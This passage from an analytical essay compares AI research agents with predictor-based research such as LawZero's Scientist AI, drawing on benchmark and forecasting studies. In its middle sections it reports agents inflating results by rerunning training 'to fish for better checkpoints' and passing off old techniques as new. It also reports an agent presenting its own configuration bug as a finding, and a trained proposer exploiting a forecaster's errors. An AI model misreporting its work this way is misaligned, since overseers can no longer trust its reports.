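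The April result from Wen and colleagues seems to show the opposite, since different starting directions did help their agents. Agents without them soon settled on the same few approaches, though they still reached almost three times the human baseline. In August, Chen and colleagues tested something similar on jailbreaks by giving each of the five agents in a team a different human idea. Those teams tried a wider range of approaches at first, but the difference disappeared within about 20 methods, and their final scores were no better. Chen and colleagues repeated each condition seven times, while Wen and colleagues ran one team of nine per condition, so the August result is stronger evidence for this kind of problem. However, the problems, models and tools all differed, so both results could be right.

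In another test, Chen and colleagues rejected any proposal that an AI judge found too obvious. The best score for sycophancy rose from 23% to 34%, while the score for power seeking stayed at 41%. In the auditor's conversations, however, the more original method was much safer on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. Originality therefore sometimes leads to a better method, but the benchmark score may not show which method is better.

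Agents also need freedom to change their plans. They did worse when Wen and colleagues made them follow fixed steps, from proposing an idea to planning, coding and full training, than when they had no set procedure. Agents that could choose their own steps tested a doubtful assumption with a quick experiment before committing to a long one. In another trial, agents did much worse when they worked from a large pool of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance. Many of the ideas sounded sensible but failed in practice, and the agents wasted time on them. These findings come from development runs, which Wen and colleagues didn't repeat at full scale.

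Sharing results may also help. In the August study, a team of five agents working on sycophancy closed 23.3% of the gap when they could read each other's results and 17.1% when they couldn't. But each figure comes from one run, and Chen and colleagues say that repeated runs of the same setup differ by more than these two figures do.

### Inventing a new method

Most of the August methods were variations on published ones, and the agents only had to improve on an untrained model. Owen and Bye (2026) set a harder target in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* Their test, InnovationEval, measures whether an agent can invent a training method as good as one that researchers published too recently for the model to have seen. The method they chose for the agents to match was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude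 Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours, at least twelve times as much as any of the five-agent teams used on a single fault, and no internet access.

Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching SDPO. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it also made training much slower. After similar amounts of training time, it achieved only 15%. Sol seems to have got even that by copying earlier methods it had access to. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

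Both agents reported better results than they had achieved. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a higher score, which Fable 5 said it did "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Their reports also presented old or useless techniques as new. Owen and Bye had to check each claim, which reduces the time an agent saves.

Besides lacking ideas, agents can struggle to carry out a method that is difficult to get working. Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training and still couldn't match its results. GPT-6 Astra rebuilt part of the method from memory and got the highest score of any agent. Fable 5.1 tried to do the same but gave up after several failed experiments. Fable 5 couldn't match the paper's results even when given its text.

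This is one test, on a method for making models more capable rather than safer. SDPO is also a hard target, since researchers published it because it worked. Many human teams with the same task and budget would probably not have matched it either. Owen and Bye didn't give any people the same task, so the result is weak evidence about how agents compare with a typical researcher. It does suggest that the August agents' speed depended on having good published methods to adapt.

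### Working without a score

Agents have the most trouble when they get no feedback on whether an attempt has worked. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that most tests of AI research use narrow tasks whose answers are easy to check. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* tested more open-ended work by giving agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The researchers who wrote the papers graded the agents' work. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions.

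The agents in the April study went from 0.23 to 0.97 in less than six days. The contrast matters for alignment research, where many questions are open in the same way. An agent can build and run experiments quickly and still have a throughput close to zero. However, two papers are a small sample, and models have improved since.

Epoch AI has run a broader test on its own work, using 11 tasks that range from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch AI's staff grade the results by the standards they apply to each other, and a score of 100% would mean they could hand the task over to a model. In the October round, the two best models averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). They did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that calls for judgement.

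A score of 65% doesn't mean the model cuts the time needed by 65%, because somebody still has to find and fix its mistakes. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A person who accepted that finding could have spent weeks following it up.

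Epoch AI ran the test again in November on six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two that lead the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra ...?*, Hong (2026) reports that none met the standard for an employee. The August agents made about 150 attempts at each fault because they could score each one on a benchmark. Without that feedback, an agent benefits much less from being able to try again every 90 minutes.

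## How many experiments can a good predictor save?

The agents in the August study found good training methods by running well over a thousand experiments. A person with a predictor can't run that many, but might not need to, because an experiment is only worth running if its result is in doubt. This is the strongest argument that research with a predictor could keep up with research by agents.

### What a filter saves

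Suppose 5% of a team's ideas for training methods work. If the team tests every idea, it runs 20 experiments for each success. Now suppose it asks a forecaster first, and the forecaster approves 70% of the good ideas and 20% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 ideas, 50 are good and 950 are bad. The forecaster approves 35 good ideas and 190 bad ones, so the team runs 225 experiments for 35 successes, or about 6.4 for each. The general formula is

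$$R = 1 + \frac{1-b}{b}\cdot\frac{f}{t}$$

where $R$ is the number of experiments per success, $b$ is the share of ideas that work, $t$ is the share of good ideas that the forecaster approves and $f$ is the share of bad ideas that it approves.

The filter cuts the number of experiments per success by a factor of three, but it also rejects 15 of the 50 good ideas, so the team needs about 29 ideas for each success instead of 20. Whether the filter saves time depends on how long it takes to come up with an idea. If an idea takes one hour to come up with and four hours to build and run, a success takes 54 hours with the filter and 100 without it. If an idea takes ten hours to come up with, a success takes 311 hours with the filter and 280 without it, so the team would do better to test every idea.

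The same filter also saves fewer experiments when more of the team's ideas are good. If half are good, it only reduces experiments per success from 2 to 1.3.

Most studies of forecasting use a simpler measure than $t$ and $f$. They show the forecaster two ideas and ask which one did better, so random guessing is right half the time. The table converts this accuracy into experiments per success for a forecaster that approves 70% of good ideas. The figures are rough because the conversion assumes that each pair contains one good idea and one bad one, and that the forecaster's scores for good and bad ideas follow bell curves of equal width.

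| Accuracy on pairs | Bad ideas approved | Experiments per success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 3.7 |
| 83% | 20% | 6.4 |
| 77% | 30% | 9.1 |
| 70% | 41% | 12.1 |
| 64% | 51% | 14.8 |
| 50% (chance) | 70% | 20 |

The forecaster saves only about a quarter of the experiments at 64% accuracy, and at 50% it saves none and still rejects 30% of the good ideas.

### How accurate are the forecasts?

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, built the first benchmark for predicting which of two AI research methods will do better in experiments. They took pairs of methods from conference papers, such as two ways of jailbreaking a model, and asked language models which one did better on more of the paper's tests. GPT-4.1 was right on about 52% of the pairs. They then fine-tuned it on 6,000 older pairs and let it search the literature, and its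 accuracy on 1,585 newer pairs rose to 77%.

Experts found the task hard too. On 45 pairs from language research, including some about alignment, the majority vote of five experts was right on 22 (49%) and the fine-tuned system on 29 (64%). With so few pairs, the size of the system's lead is uncertain. The experts also spent only about nine minutes on each pair.

A harder test used 33 unpublished ideas, each paired with an existing method. Researchers had spent an average of 103 hours implementing each idea, so a reliable forecast would have saved a lot of work. The system was right on 21 of the 33, or 64%. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve.

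A successor from May 2026, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, used public leaderboards, which rank methods by their scores on a shared test. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan collected 11,488 pairs of ideas and fine-tuned a small model with eight billion parameters. It was right on 77% of the test pairs, compared with 61% for GPT-5. An answer counted as right only if the model picked the better idea when the pair was shown in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. Wen and colleagues used the same rule, so both studies' figures somewhat understate accuracy compared with the table above.

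However, the test ideas came from the same years as the training ideas, so the models may already have been exposed to some of the results. When Mule and colleagues tested the same model on newer pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and chemistry, its accuracy fell to 46%, about the same as GPT-5's.

Picking the better of two ideas doesn't show how much better it is. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked five current models to predict the score after a code change. They analysed 269 ideas for eight small tasks, such as spotting toxic comments and predicting taxi fares. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted whether the score would get better or worse for 82% of the ideas. Its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in the results ($R^2 = 0.49$). Bansal and colleagues calculate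 that a team that always ran the idea the model predicted would do best would get about 70% of the gain from the idea that was actually best.

Results varied widely around that average, with Opus 5.5 reaching an $R^2$ of 0.94 on toxic comments but only 0.39 on recognising dog breeds. The mix of ideas was also unusual, because Bansal and colleagues had asked for half of them to make the score worse. They conclude that forecasts can help decide which experiments to run first but can't yet replace running them. Skipping one of their runs would have saved only 15 minutes at most.

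*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested forecasts on more demanding work. Human and AI researchers had designed series of experiments, with up to 40 GPU-hours per series. Models predicted the scores of 1,173 of these experiments from a description and the earlier results in the series. The paper measures error relative to how much scores in the series usually change from one experiment to the next. Repeating the last score gives an error of 0.61. Even a perfect forecaster would have an error of about 0.21, because repeated training runs differ by chance. The best models have closed half the gap between the two. If the trend since 2023 continues, models will have closed 90% of it by October 2030.

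A forecaster whose numbers are consistently too low can still be used to rank ideas, but a team deciding whether an idea is worth running at all needs calibrated probabilities, so that about one in ten of the ideas rated at 10% succeed. There is little evidence on how well calibrated forecasters are. Neither Wen and colleagues nor Mule and colleagues report calibration. All five models that Bansal and colleagues tested underestimated large effects. When the true change was two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically predicted 1.2.

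*Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most encouraging evidence on calibration. It tested a forecaster on 18,438 comparisons between solutions to machine-learning tasks. The forecaster was right 61.5% of the time, but its confidence was a good guide to when it was right. A team could therefore follow the confident forecasts and run experiments for the rest. If LawZero's Predictor turns out to be well calibrated, it could save experiments in the same way.

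### Spending a fixed budget better

A forecaster can be wrong about some ideas and still be useful, as long as it puts some of the best ones near the top of the list. Wang, Liu and colleagues studied this in *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026), using records of 2,653 experiments on training and running language models. The experiments took 172,000 GPU-hours, an average of about 65 each, so skipping even one would save a lot of compute.

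The score measures how well a model's ranking of untried changes matches the true ranking, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.51 on average without any records of earlier experiments, and 0.77 when its prompt included results from earlier experiments on the same system. In a separate test, records from other systems raised the score from 0.63 to 0.73.

Wang and colleagues then used the forecaster to run a search. In each of eight rounds, it received 16 new candidate changes and chose three to test. After 24 experiments, the best improvement was 15.8% larger if the forecaster started with records from the same system, and 11.6% larger if it started with records from other systems.

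These percentages compare the forecaster with a version of itself that started without records, so they don't measure the full value of forecasting. A related test on the same system gives a better measure by comparing the forecaster with random choice. A team that picks three of 16 candidates at random often misses the best one and so gets less improvement than it could have. The forecaster reduced that loss by 79% without records and by 95% with them.

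Forecasts can also save part of an experiment by helping researchers stop weaker runs early. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) showed models the first 20% of each of 682 real training runs, with its settings and code, and asked how the run would continue. In two groups of pretraining experiments, continuing only the run that GPT-5.6 Sol expected to win used 33.5% and 42.6% less training than the usual approach of keeping the current leaders. The chosen runs ended very close to the best result.

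This worked only for pretraining. For fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the forecasts were no better than keeping the runs that were already ahead. That is a problem for alignment research because attempts to train away faults such as sycophancy usually rely on those two methods. No forecaster could reliably warn that a run would fail, either. When allowed one false alarm for every five healthy runs, all but one of the monitors missed more than half of the failures. The exception relied on a signal that was also used to label many of those runs as failures.

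### Why new ideas are the hardest to forecast

Forecasters are less accurate on ideas unlike those they have learned from. Accuracy fell from 77% to 64% when Wen and colleagues moved from published to unpublished ideas, and from 77% to 46% when Mule and colleagues moved to other fields. Zhao and colleagues explain that a forecaster can rely on memory for a familiar component but has to understand how a design works if nobody has tried it. They add that failures are among the outcomes researchers least often write up, so models have had few to learn from.

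Current models do have some of this understanding. In one test by Zhao and colleagues, the forecaster saw a run only up to a certain point, after which a change to the code froze part of the network. Working from a description, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 correctly picked which of two runs would end better in all 36 pairs. GPT-5.6 Sol also predicted the size of the effect fairly well (0.098, against a true value of 0.116). But freezing part of a network is a well-known technique, so this is still some way from forecasting the effect of a new one.

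Another problem is that a team that asks about hundreds of ideas and picks the one with the highest forecast will tend to pick an idea that the forecaster overrates. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one model to propose changes to the training of language models and rewarded it when a second model, the forecaster, predicted a large improvement. The forecaster had the results of 100 real experiments. Early in the first model's training, the forecaster could tell which of two proposals was better 72% of the time. By the end it was right only 37% of the time, which is worse than chance, because the first model had learned to make proposals that the forecaster overrated.

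Real experiments largely fixed this. Lin and colleagues regularly tested some of the highest-rated proposals and gave the forecaster the results, which kept its accuracy at 61%. Testing these proposals worked much better than testing random ones because it caught the forecaster's most harmful mistakes. With 200 real experiments, their method found larger improvements than a frontier model with 300 in its prompt, and gathering the data cost a third less. Forecasts therefore reduced the number of experiments needed, but only because the team kept running some.

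A person who compares ten ideas would exploit a forecaster's errors far less than a training process that generates thousands. An ideal Bayesian predictor wouldn't have this problem, because its probabilities would already allow for the chance that an idea only looks good. LawZero's Predictor would approximate that ideal, but its errors would probably be largest for unusual ideas.

The value of an experiment also depends on how uncertain its result is. A team can skip an idea if a calibrated predictor gives it a 2% chance of working, but still has to run the experiment if the chance is 50%. Most of the saving is therefore likely to come from routine work, such as trying a slightly different learning rate. Even a good predictor may be unsure whether a model trained to be honest will still lie when it has more to gain.

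A team that skips experiments can also miss surprising results. In the dog-breed task, GPT-6 Astra suggested a change that was supposed to make the score worse, and Opus 5.5 predicted that it would. The change instead improved the score by one standard deviation, which a team that trusted the forecast would have missed.

### One query for a whole research programme

At the extreme, a predictor could forecast the findings of an entire research programme. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) explains how this might work with a predictor that, unlike LawZero's, continues a text or other record of the world. The user gives it an observation, such as a researcher starting a project, and asks what someone would observe a year later. To answer well, the model has to predict what the researcher did during that year. If it could, one query would replace a year of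 research, and a predictor would be much faster than any agent that has to run its experiments.

But the answer can only be as good as the forecasts it depends on. Suppose a project consists of 20 experiments, and each result determines the next experiment. A predictor with an 80% chance of getting each result right will get all 20 right only about 1% of the time ($0.8^{20}$). At 95%, it will still do so only 36% of the time. The report might contain a useful idea even if some of the results are wrong, and people could run the most important experiment to check. For now, then, such a query looks more useful for generating ideas than for establishing findings.

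The user can also only specify what someone observes. For example, they can ask the model to assume that a paper claiming to solve a certain problem exists, but not that the claim is correct. The more impressive the paper, the less likely it is that a human team wrote it, so the model may instead predict what an advanced AI would have written, perhaps one trying to mislead its readers. Hubinger and colleagues discuss ways to steer the model toward human authors, but they expect the approach to reach only slightly beyond human ability. They also point out that a model trained on past data may not predict the future reliably.

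LawZero's design avoids part of this problem, because its Predictor would judge whether a finding is true instead of writing a plausible report. But a person or the Explainer would have to propose the finding first. Few researchers have pursued the original idea. According to *the case for predictive models*, reactions to the paper were mostly positive, but its ideas "largely failed to gain traction".

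### Agents can use the same forecasts

The measured savings in this section come from automated systems. Zheng and colleagues built an agent that forecasts which solutions will do well and runs only the promising ones. It reached good results six times as fast as agents that ran everything, and its final results were 6% better. None of the studies gave forecasts to human researchers and measured how much time that saved them.

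*AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues at Meta, 2026) tested an agent on 20 machine-learning tasks, with 24 hours on one GPU for each. At every step, the agent wrote 15 candidates for the next version of its solution. A language model predicted the best one by comparing them in a knockout tournament, and the agent ran only the winner. The agent took about 15 hours to match what it achieved in 24 hours without predictions, a speedup of about 1.6 times. The same model wrote the candidates and compared them, so the agent didn't need a specialised predictor to benefit.

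The average final scores show how much room for improvement is left:

| How the agent chose what to run | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 |
| Forecasts from reading the code and earlier results | 0.711 |
| Forecasts after small pilot experiments | 0.729 |
| By running every candidate, with no charge for the extra time | 0.748 |

Reading alone achieved 42% of the possible gain, and pilot experiments raised this to 70%. A predictor can't run pilots, so a person would have to. For some kinds of forecast, this may not be a large handicap. When Zhao and colleagues let their forecasters run code and search the literature, the cost rose by a factor of 2 to 18 and the forecasts hardly improved.

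If agents and people use equally good forecasts, both need fewer experiments and the gap between them stays the same. In the earlier estimate from Chen and colleagues' data, five agents tested methods 28 times as fast as one person spending two hours on each. The table below combines that figure with the invented example in which 5% of ideas work. It excludes the time people need to come up with ideas.

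| Accuracy of the person's predictor | Accuracy of the agents' forecaster | Lead of five agents over one person |
|---|---|---|
| No forecasts | No forecasts | 28x |
| 83% | No forecasts | 9x |
| 83% | 83% | 28x |
| 90% | 77% | 11x |
| Perfect | No forecasts | 1.4x |

Good forecasts can therefore help a person make up for most of the agents' speed advantage, but only if the agents don't have good forecasts too. Even perfect forecasts wouldn't quite close the gap in this example, because the person still has to run one experiment for each success.

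So the predictor has to forecast better than the agents do. It might, since special training can help, as it did for Wen and colleagues' system. But a company with such a predictor could let its agents consult it, and the agents would then regain their lead. The predictor's advantage lasts only if the company keeps the predictor away from its agents or decides not to use agents.

Agents can also improve their forecasts faster. Wang and colleagues compared 13 models and found that the weakest model with records of past experiments ranked ideas slightly better (0.64) than the strongest model without them (0.62). Agents that run many experiments soon collect far more of these records than one person can, though the person could catch up by using records that other people share.

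Agents are already good at choosing experiments when they have a clear score to aim for. In the main part of *TasteVal*, models and human experts only designed experiments, and a separate coding agent ran them. The best model, Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best expert on each task (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The experts had no AI help, so a good predictor might have narrowed that lead. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scores on four tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell by about half, although four tasks are too few to be sure how large the drop is.

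Forecasts matter most when each experiment takes a long time. In Chen and colleagues' larger experiments, which took about six hours each, one agent did the work of only 1.4 people. A person whose predictor cut the number of experiments to a third would be about twice as fast as an agent without forecasts. With the same forecasts, the agent would be 1.4 times as fast as the person. For research of this kind, good forecasts affect speed more than the choice between a person and an agent.

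## Must a human pose every query to a predictor?

A program, rather than a person, can pose the questions to a predictor. A system counts as a predictor because of its training and because it returns only probabilities or answers, and neither changes when a program asks the questions.

Programs already pose questions to ordinary language models. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) sent the same 1,590 questions about probabilities to each of seven models. A person typing one question a minute would need more than 26 hours to ask one model all of them. The cost ranged from about $1 to $70 per model.

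### From typed questions to an automatic loop

In an earlier example, each half-hour run took 20 minutes of a person's time. Suppose the person spends 5 of those minutes reading the last result, 10 questioning the predictor and 5 starting the next run. The table shows what happens as code takes over more of this work. The figures are invented and are based on an eight-hour workday.

| What code does | Person's time per pass | Cycle time | Passes a day, one at a time | Passes a day, five machines |
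|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 minutes | 50 minutes | about 10 | 24 |
| Sends a batch of questions the person wrote | 15 minutes | 45 minutes | about 11 | 32 |
| Writes the questions and ranks the experiments | 11 minutes | 41 minutes | about 12 | 43 |
| Also launches the runs and records the results | 2 minutes on average | 30 minutes | 48 | 240 |

A person who writes ten questions at once doesn't have to wait for each answer before asking the next. The table's figures are based on the assumption that this halves the questioning time. The saving is small because the person still has to think of the questions.

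**Ranking.** Code can generate questions from a template. Five training methods, ten learning rates and twenty mixtures of training data make 1,000 possible experiments. The code can then score each one by its expected information, which is how much the result should reduce uncertainty about which theory is right:

$$I = H\Big(\sum_k P(z_k)\,p_k\Big) - \sum_k P(z_k)\,H(p_k)$$

Here $P(z_k)$ is the probability of theory $k$, $p_k$ is the probability of a given result if that theory is right, and $H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ measures uncertainty in bits. Suppose two theories of why a model flatters its users are equally likely. If a result has a 90% chance under one theory and a 10% chance under the other, the experiment yields 0.53 bits on average. If the chances are 60% and 50%, it yields 0.007 bits, so the first experiment should come long before the second.

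With three theories, ranking 1,000 experiments takes 3,003 predictions: one for each theory, and one for each experiment under each theory. Typing the questions at one a minute would take a person 50 hours. At the prices Potash paid, the predictions would cost between about $1 and $130. Questions about real experiments would cost more because they need longer descriptions. Bengio and colleagues (2025) argue that turning predictions into experimental designs in this way means scientific discovery doesn't need agents trained by reinforcement learning.

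In the table, automatic ranking shortens the cycle by only four minutes. Its main benefit is that the person can choose from 1,000 candidates instead of ten, which helps only if the forecasts are good.

The ranking also combines several predictions, so they have to be consistent with one another. Potash tested this by asking each model for the probability of an event directly, then asking separately for the probabilities of its possible causes and of the event given each cause. The direct answer should match the probability calculated from the other answers. The two differed by an average of 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger inconsistencies that persisted when Potash reworded the questions, so asking again wouldn't remove them.

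This test can also save human time. In every model, answers with a large mismatch had average errors 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as those of consistent answers. Code can measure the mismatch without knowing the right answer, so it could send a person only the questions whose answers have a large mismatch. The check takes seven predictions per question when there are three possible causes.

The biggest change comes when code also starts the chosen experiment, reads the score and includes it in the next question. The loop then runs through nights and weekends. If a person reviews one pass in ten afterwards, five machines complete 240 passes a day, as many as the five agents in the earlier example.

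Fixed code can only vary what somebody has already built. Suppose a person needs two hours to test a new training method, including 100 minutes of writing and debugging code. They can test four methods in an eight-hour day. Automating the other 20 minutes raises that to 4.8.

### How the Scientist AI scaffold works

LawZero's design already includes a scaffold that can query the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues put any agency the system needs into the scaffold's code, where people can inspect it, and use the Predictor to check the code's proposed actions.

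Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe how this would work for actions. The scaffold receives a goal, makes a plan and proposes a step, such as installing a software patch. The Predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix the fault, interrupt a service or create a new weakness. Thresholds that people set in advance determine whether the action goes ahead, goes to a person or another check, or is replaced by something safer, so a person sees only some of the steps.

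The guardrail on answers needs three predictions for each answer it releases:

1. the answer itself;
2. the probability of a specified harm if the system releases the answer;
3. the probability of the same harm if it withholds the answer.

So the guardrail adds two predictions per answer. Because the harm from withholding doesn't depend on what the answer is, code can request that estimate at the same time as the answer. The wait then roughly doubles instead of tripling.

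Some forecasts change what they predict, as when a price forecast moves the market. For these, the scaffold makes at least one more prediction to check that the forecast would still hold after its release. A forecast of a training run rarely changes the run's outcome.

The Explainer can multiply the number of calls. A prediction that averages over four sets of five explanatory statements takes 24 calls, because each set requires one call per statement and one for the answer. Three such predictions take 72 calls, which would last six minutes if each call took five seconds and they ran one after another. This is a fifth of a half-hour run but less than 2% of a six-hour one, and many of the calls could run in parallel.

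The guardrail also needs fewer predictions if it checks only what leaves the system. If code ranks 1,000 experiments internally and releases forecasts for the best ten, the guardrail adds 20 predictions to the 3,003. Checking every intermediate answer would add 6,006. Either way, the cost should fall over time. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has dropped by a factor of 5 to 13 a year since 2023.

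### What abstentions cost

Abstentions could slow research far more than the extra predictions. If releasing an answer would raise the estimated risk of harm too much, the scaffold returns "noprediction" instead. LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. Alignment researchers may trigger abstentions more often than most scientists, because they ask how to jailbreak models or train deceptive ones for tests.

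The delay from an abstention depends on what the code does next. Suppose a loop runs half-hour experiments back to back from five in the afternoon until nine the next morning, enough time for 32. If an abstention stops the loop until a person arrives, a 2% abstention rate cuts the average night's work to about 23 experiments, and a 10% rate cuts it to about 9. If the code instead moves on to the next experiment, it loses almost no time. The skipped experiment may be important, though, so somebody has to decide whether to run it by hand.

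Automation could lead to more abstentions. Many answers that are each acceptable could add up to a serious risk, so Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing a fixed risk allowance among the answers. With an equal split, a loop that releases 100 times as many answers has a hundredth of the allowance for each. They leave the details to future work.

They also leave open how to make a safety case for scaffolds that act as agents. A cautious lab might therefore let code rank the experiments but require a person to approve each launch. By the table's figures, this requirement would limit the lab to 43 passes a day instead of 240.

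### What LawZero has built so far

LawZero appears to have published no measurements of how accurate its Predictor is, how often it abstains or how much it speeds up research. The July 2026 paper is theoretical and leaves empirical tests to later work. In November, Be Giant still described the system as something LawZero was trying to build.

LawZero does have more money to build a research assistant. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports that the governments of Canada and Germany have provided CAN$300 million. But LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail for existing models, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*.

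Potash's results are no substitute for such measurements, because they come from ordinary language models that never had LawZero's training.

### Do systems that choose their own actions learn faster?

The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that a system that only answers questions will lose to one that acts, partly because waiting for people limits the whole system's speed under Amdahl's law. Keeping a person involved also does more harm as the AI improves. In chess played by teams of people and computers, people at first chose most of the moves. By around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a wrong click.

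The other reason is that acting makes a system better at learning. An agent can choose which data to study, how long to work on a problem and what to try next. Suppose researchers want to know, to the nearest tenth of a percentage point, at what share of flattering examples in its training data a model becomes sycophantic. Testing the middle of the remaining range each time would narrow about 1,000 possible answers to one in about ten runs, while testing shares at random could take hundreds.

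Branwen's strongest example is AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program. It reached professional level by learning to predict human moves, but became superhuman only by playing against itself, which let it explore positions that no human game contained. Branwen argues that a system that learns from a fixed dataset can give its best guess but cannot improve itself beyond that.

Branwen adds that an agent can always choose not to act, so it should never do worse than a tool. This holds only if the agent learns when acting doesn't help. Branwen also accepts that agents can be harder to build and need much more computing power to train.

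LawZero replies by separating two kinds of agency. Explicit agency is a goal that people write into the scaffold's code, where others can read it. Implicit agency is an unspecified goal that a model picks up in training, for example by imitating people or by earning rewards for the effects of its answers. LawZero accepts explicit agency and tries to prevent the implicit kind. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe agency as a combination of intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the actions open to a system). They want to limit goal-directedness and affordances without limiting intelligence.

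This answers much of Branwen's argument about speed. A few lines of ordinary code can test the middle of the remaining range or pick the experiment with the highest expected information, and neither task requires a model with goals of its own. Branwen's examples are therefore partly a case for automating the loop, which a predictor allows.

The AlphaGo example is harder to answer, because AlphaGo improved by training on the results of its own moves. LawZero rules out rewarding the Predictor for the effects of its answers. Those effects can enter its training data only in a later training run, as ordinary observations. During a project, the Predictor can learn from new results only when the code includes them in a question.

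That may not be much of a handicap for now. Chen and colleagues' agents also learned from earlier attempts by reading notes, without retraining between passes. But companies can train agents in advance by rewarding successful research, and a predictor has to do without that training.

Explicit code also slows research when a project changes direction, because somebody has to rewrite the scaffold's rules and have them audited again, whereas an agent can change its own plan. Wen and colleagues' agents did worse when they had to follow fixed steps, so this loss of flexibility could matter.

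### Where the speed gap comes from

In the earlier estimate from Chen and colleagues' data, five agents tested 160 training methods in two days, 28 times as fast as a person spending two hours on each. Suppose that person now has code that questions the predictor, launches runs on five machines around the clock and records the results. They spend time only on methods that need new code, at 100 minutes each. The agents' lead then depends on how many methods those are:

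| Methods that need new code | Time for 160 methods | Lead of five agents |
|---|---|---|
| All | 47 days | 23x |
| Half | 23 days | 12x |
| One in ten | 5 days | 2.3x |
| None | 2 days | none |

When the experiments only vary settings in existing code, the whole gap comes from the rule that people do everything except predict. When every experiment needs a new program, dropping that rule for everything but the programming cuts the lead from 28 to 23. Most of the remaining gap comes from the predictor itself, which outputs probabilities and can't write programs. Asking the questions by hand takes only 10 of the 120 minutes per method, so it explains little of the gap in either case.

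Even the programming limit may not be absolute. Bengio and colleagues argue that a good Predictor would contain the same information as a language model, because code could query it for the likely next word in a text. A scaffold could write programs one word at a time this way, but nobody has tested this with their design. A scaffold could also get the code from an ordinary AI agent and use the Predictor to check it. That could bring the speed close to an agent's, but Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the whole system might then be an agent, even though the Predictor isn't.

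## What limits the speed of both designs?

Even if agents did most of the research work, or a predictor with a good scaffold left people little to do, experiments would still take hardware and time to run, and someone would still have to decide whether to believe the results. Agents usually reach these limits first because they work faster, so the limits tend to narrow their lead over predictors.

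### Nine hundred times as much labour

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine a company replacing each employee with 30 AI copies that had the same skills but thought 30 times as fast, giving it 900 times as much labour. The company's computing power for experiments would keep growing at the usual rate, and the copies would run on separate hardware.

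The researchers guessed that AI progress would be roughly 2 to 20 times as fast, and stressed how uncertain they were. Each gave at least one estimate of how long a given amount of progress would take:

| Researcher | Progress that normally takes | Time with 900 times the labour | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 4 to 5 years | 2x to 2.5x |
| 2 | 5 years | 18 months | 3.3x |
| 3 | 60 years | 3 years | 20x |
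| 4 | 10 years | 3 to 4 years | 2.5x to 3.3x |
| 5 | 10 years | 1 to 2 years | 5x to 10x |

Most of them thought the main constraint would be how long experiments take to run. One said experiments were already waiting for computing power, so extra labour wouldn't help enormously.

They expected small experiments to speed up more than large ones. Most of the time in a small experiment goes to writing the code, which the copies could cut to almost nothing. The copies would save less time on large experiments, because researchers usually find the bugs in small trial runs first. But small experiments can't always replace large ones. For example, one researcher said training on human feedback might not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2, even though it works on GPT-3 and GPT-4.

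The interviewers also asked how much time better-designed experiments would save, which is close to asking how much a good predictor would help. Two researchers thought the experimental part of a project would go only 10% to 15% faster. Two others thought it would go at least twice as fast, and perhaps four or five times as fast. One argument for a small gain was that many people already choose experiments very well, and that noise in the results limits how much better anyone could get.

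The sample was only five people, whom the interviewers found through their own contacts. Forethought thinks they best represent researchers who expect fast progress. The five were also imagining agents that didn't exist yet. Still, even the most optimistic of them expected 900 times the labour to produce only about 20 times the progress.

### Can labour replace computing power?

Extra labour remains useful when hardware is scarce if people or agents can make up for missing experiments by thinking harder about the ones they run. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, which Kwa used for code and other work, can also describe this trade-off. If labour and computing power start out equally important, research effort is

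$$F = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\,C^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,L^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}\right)^{\sigma/(\sigma-1)}$$

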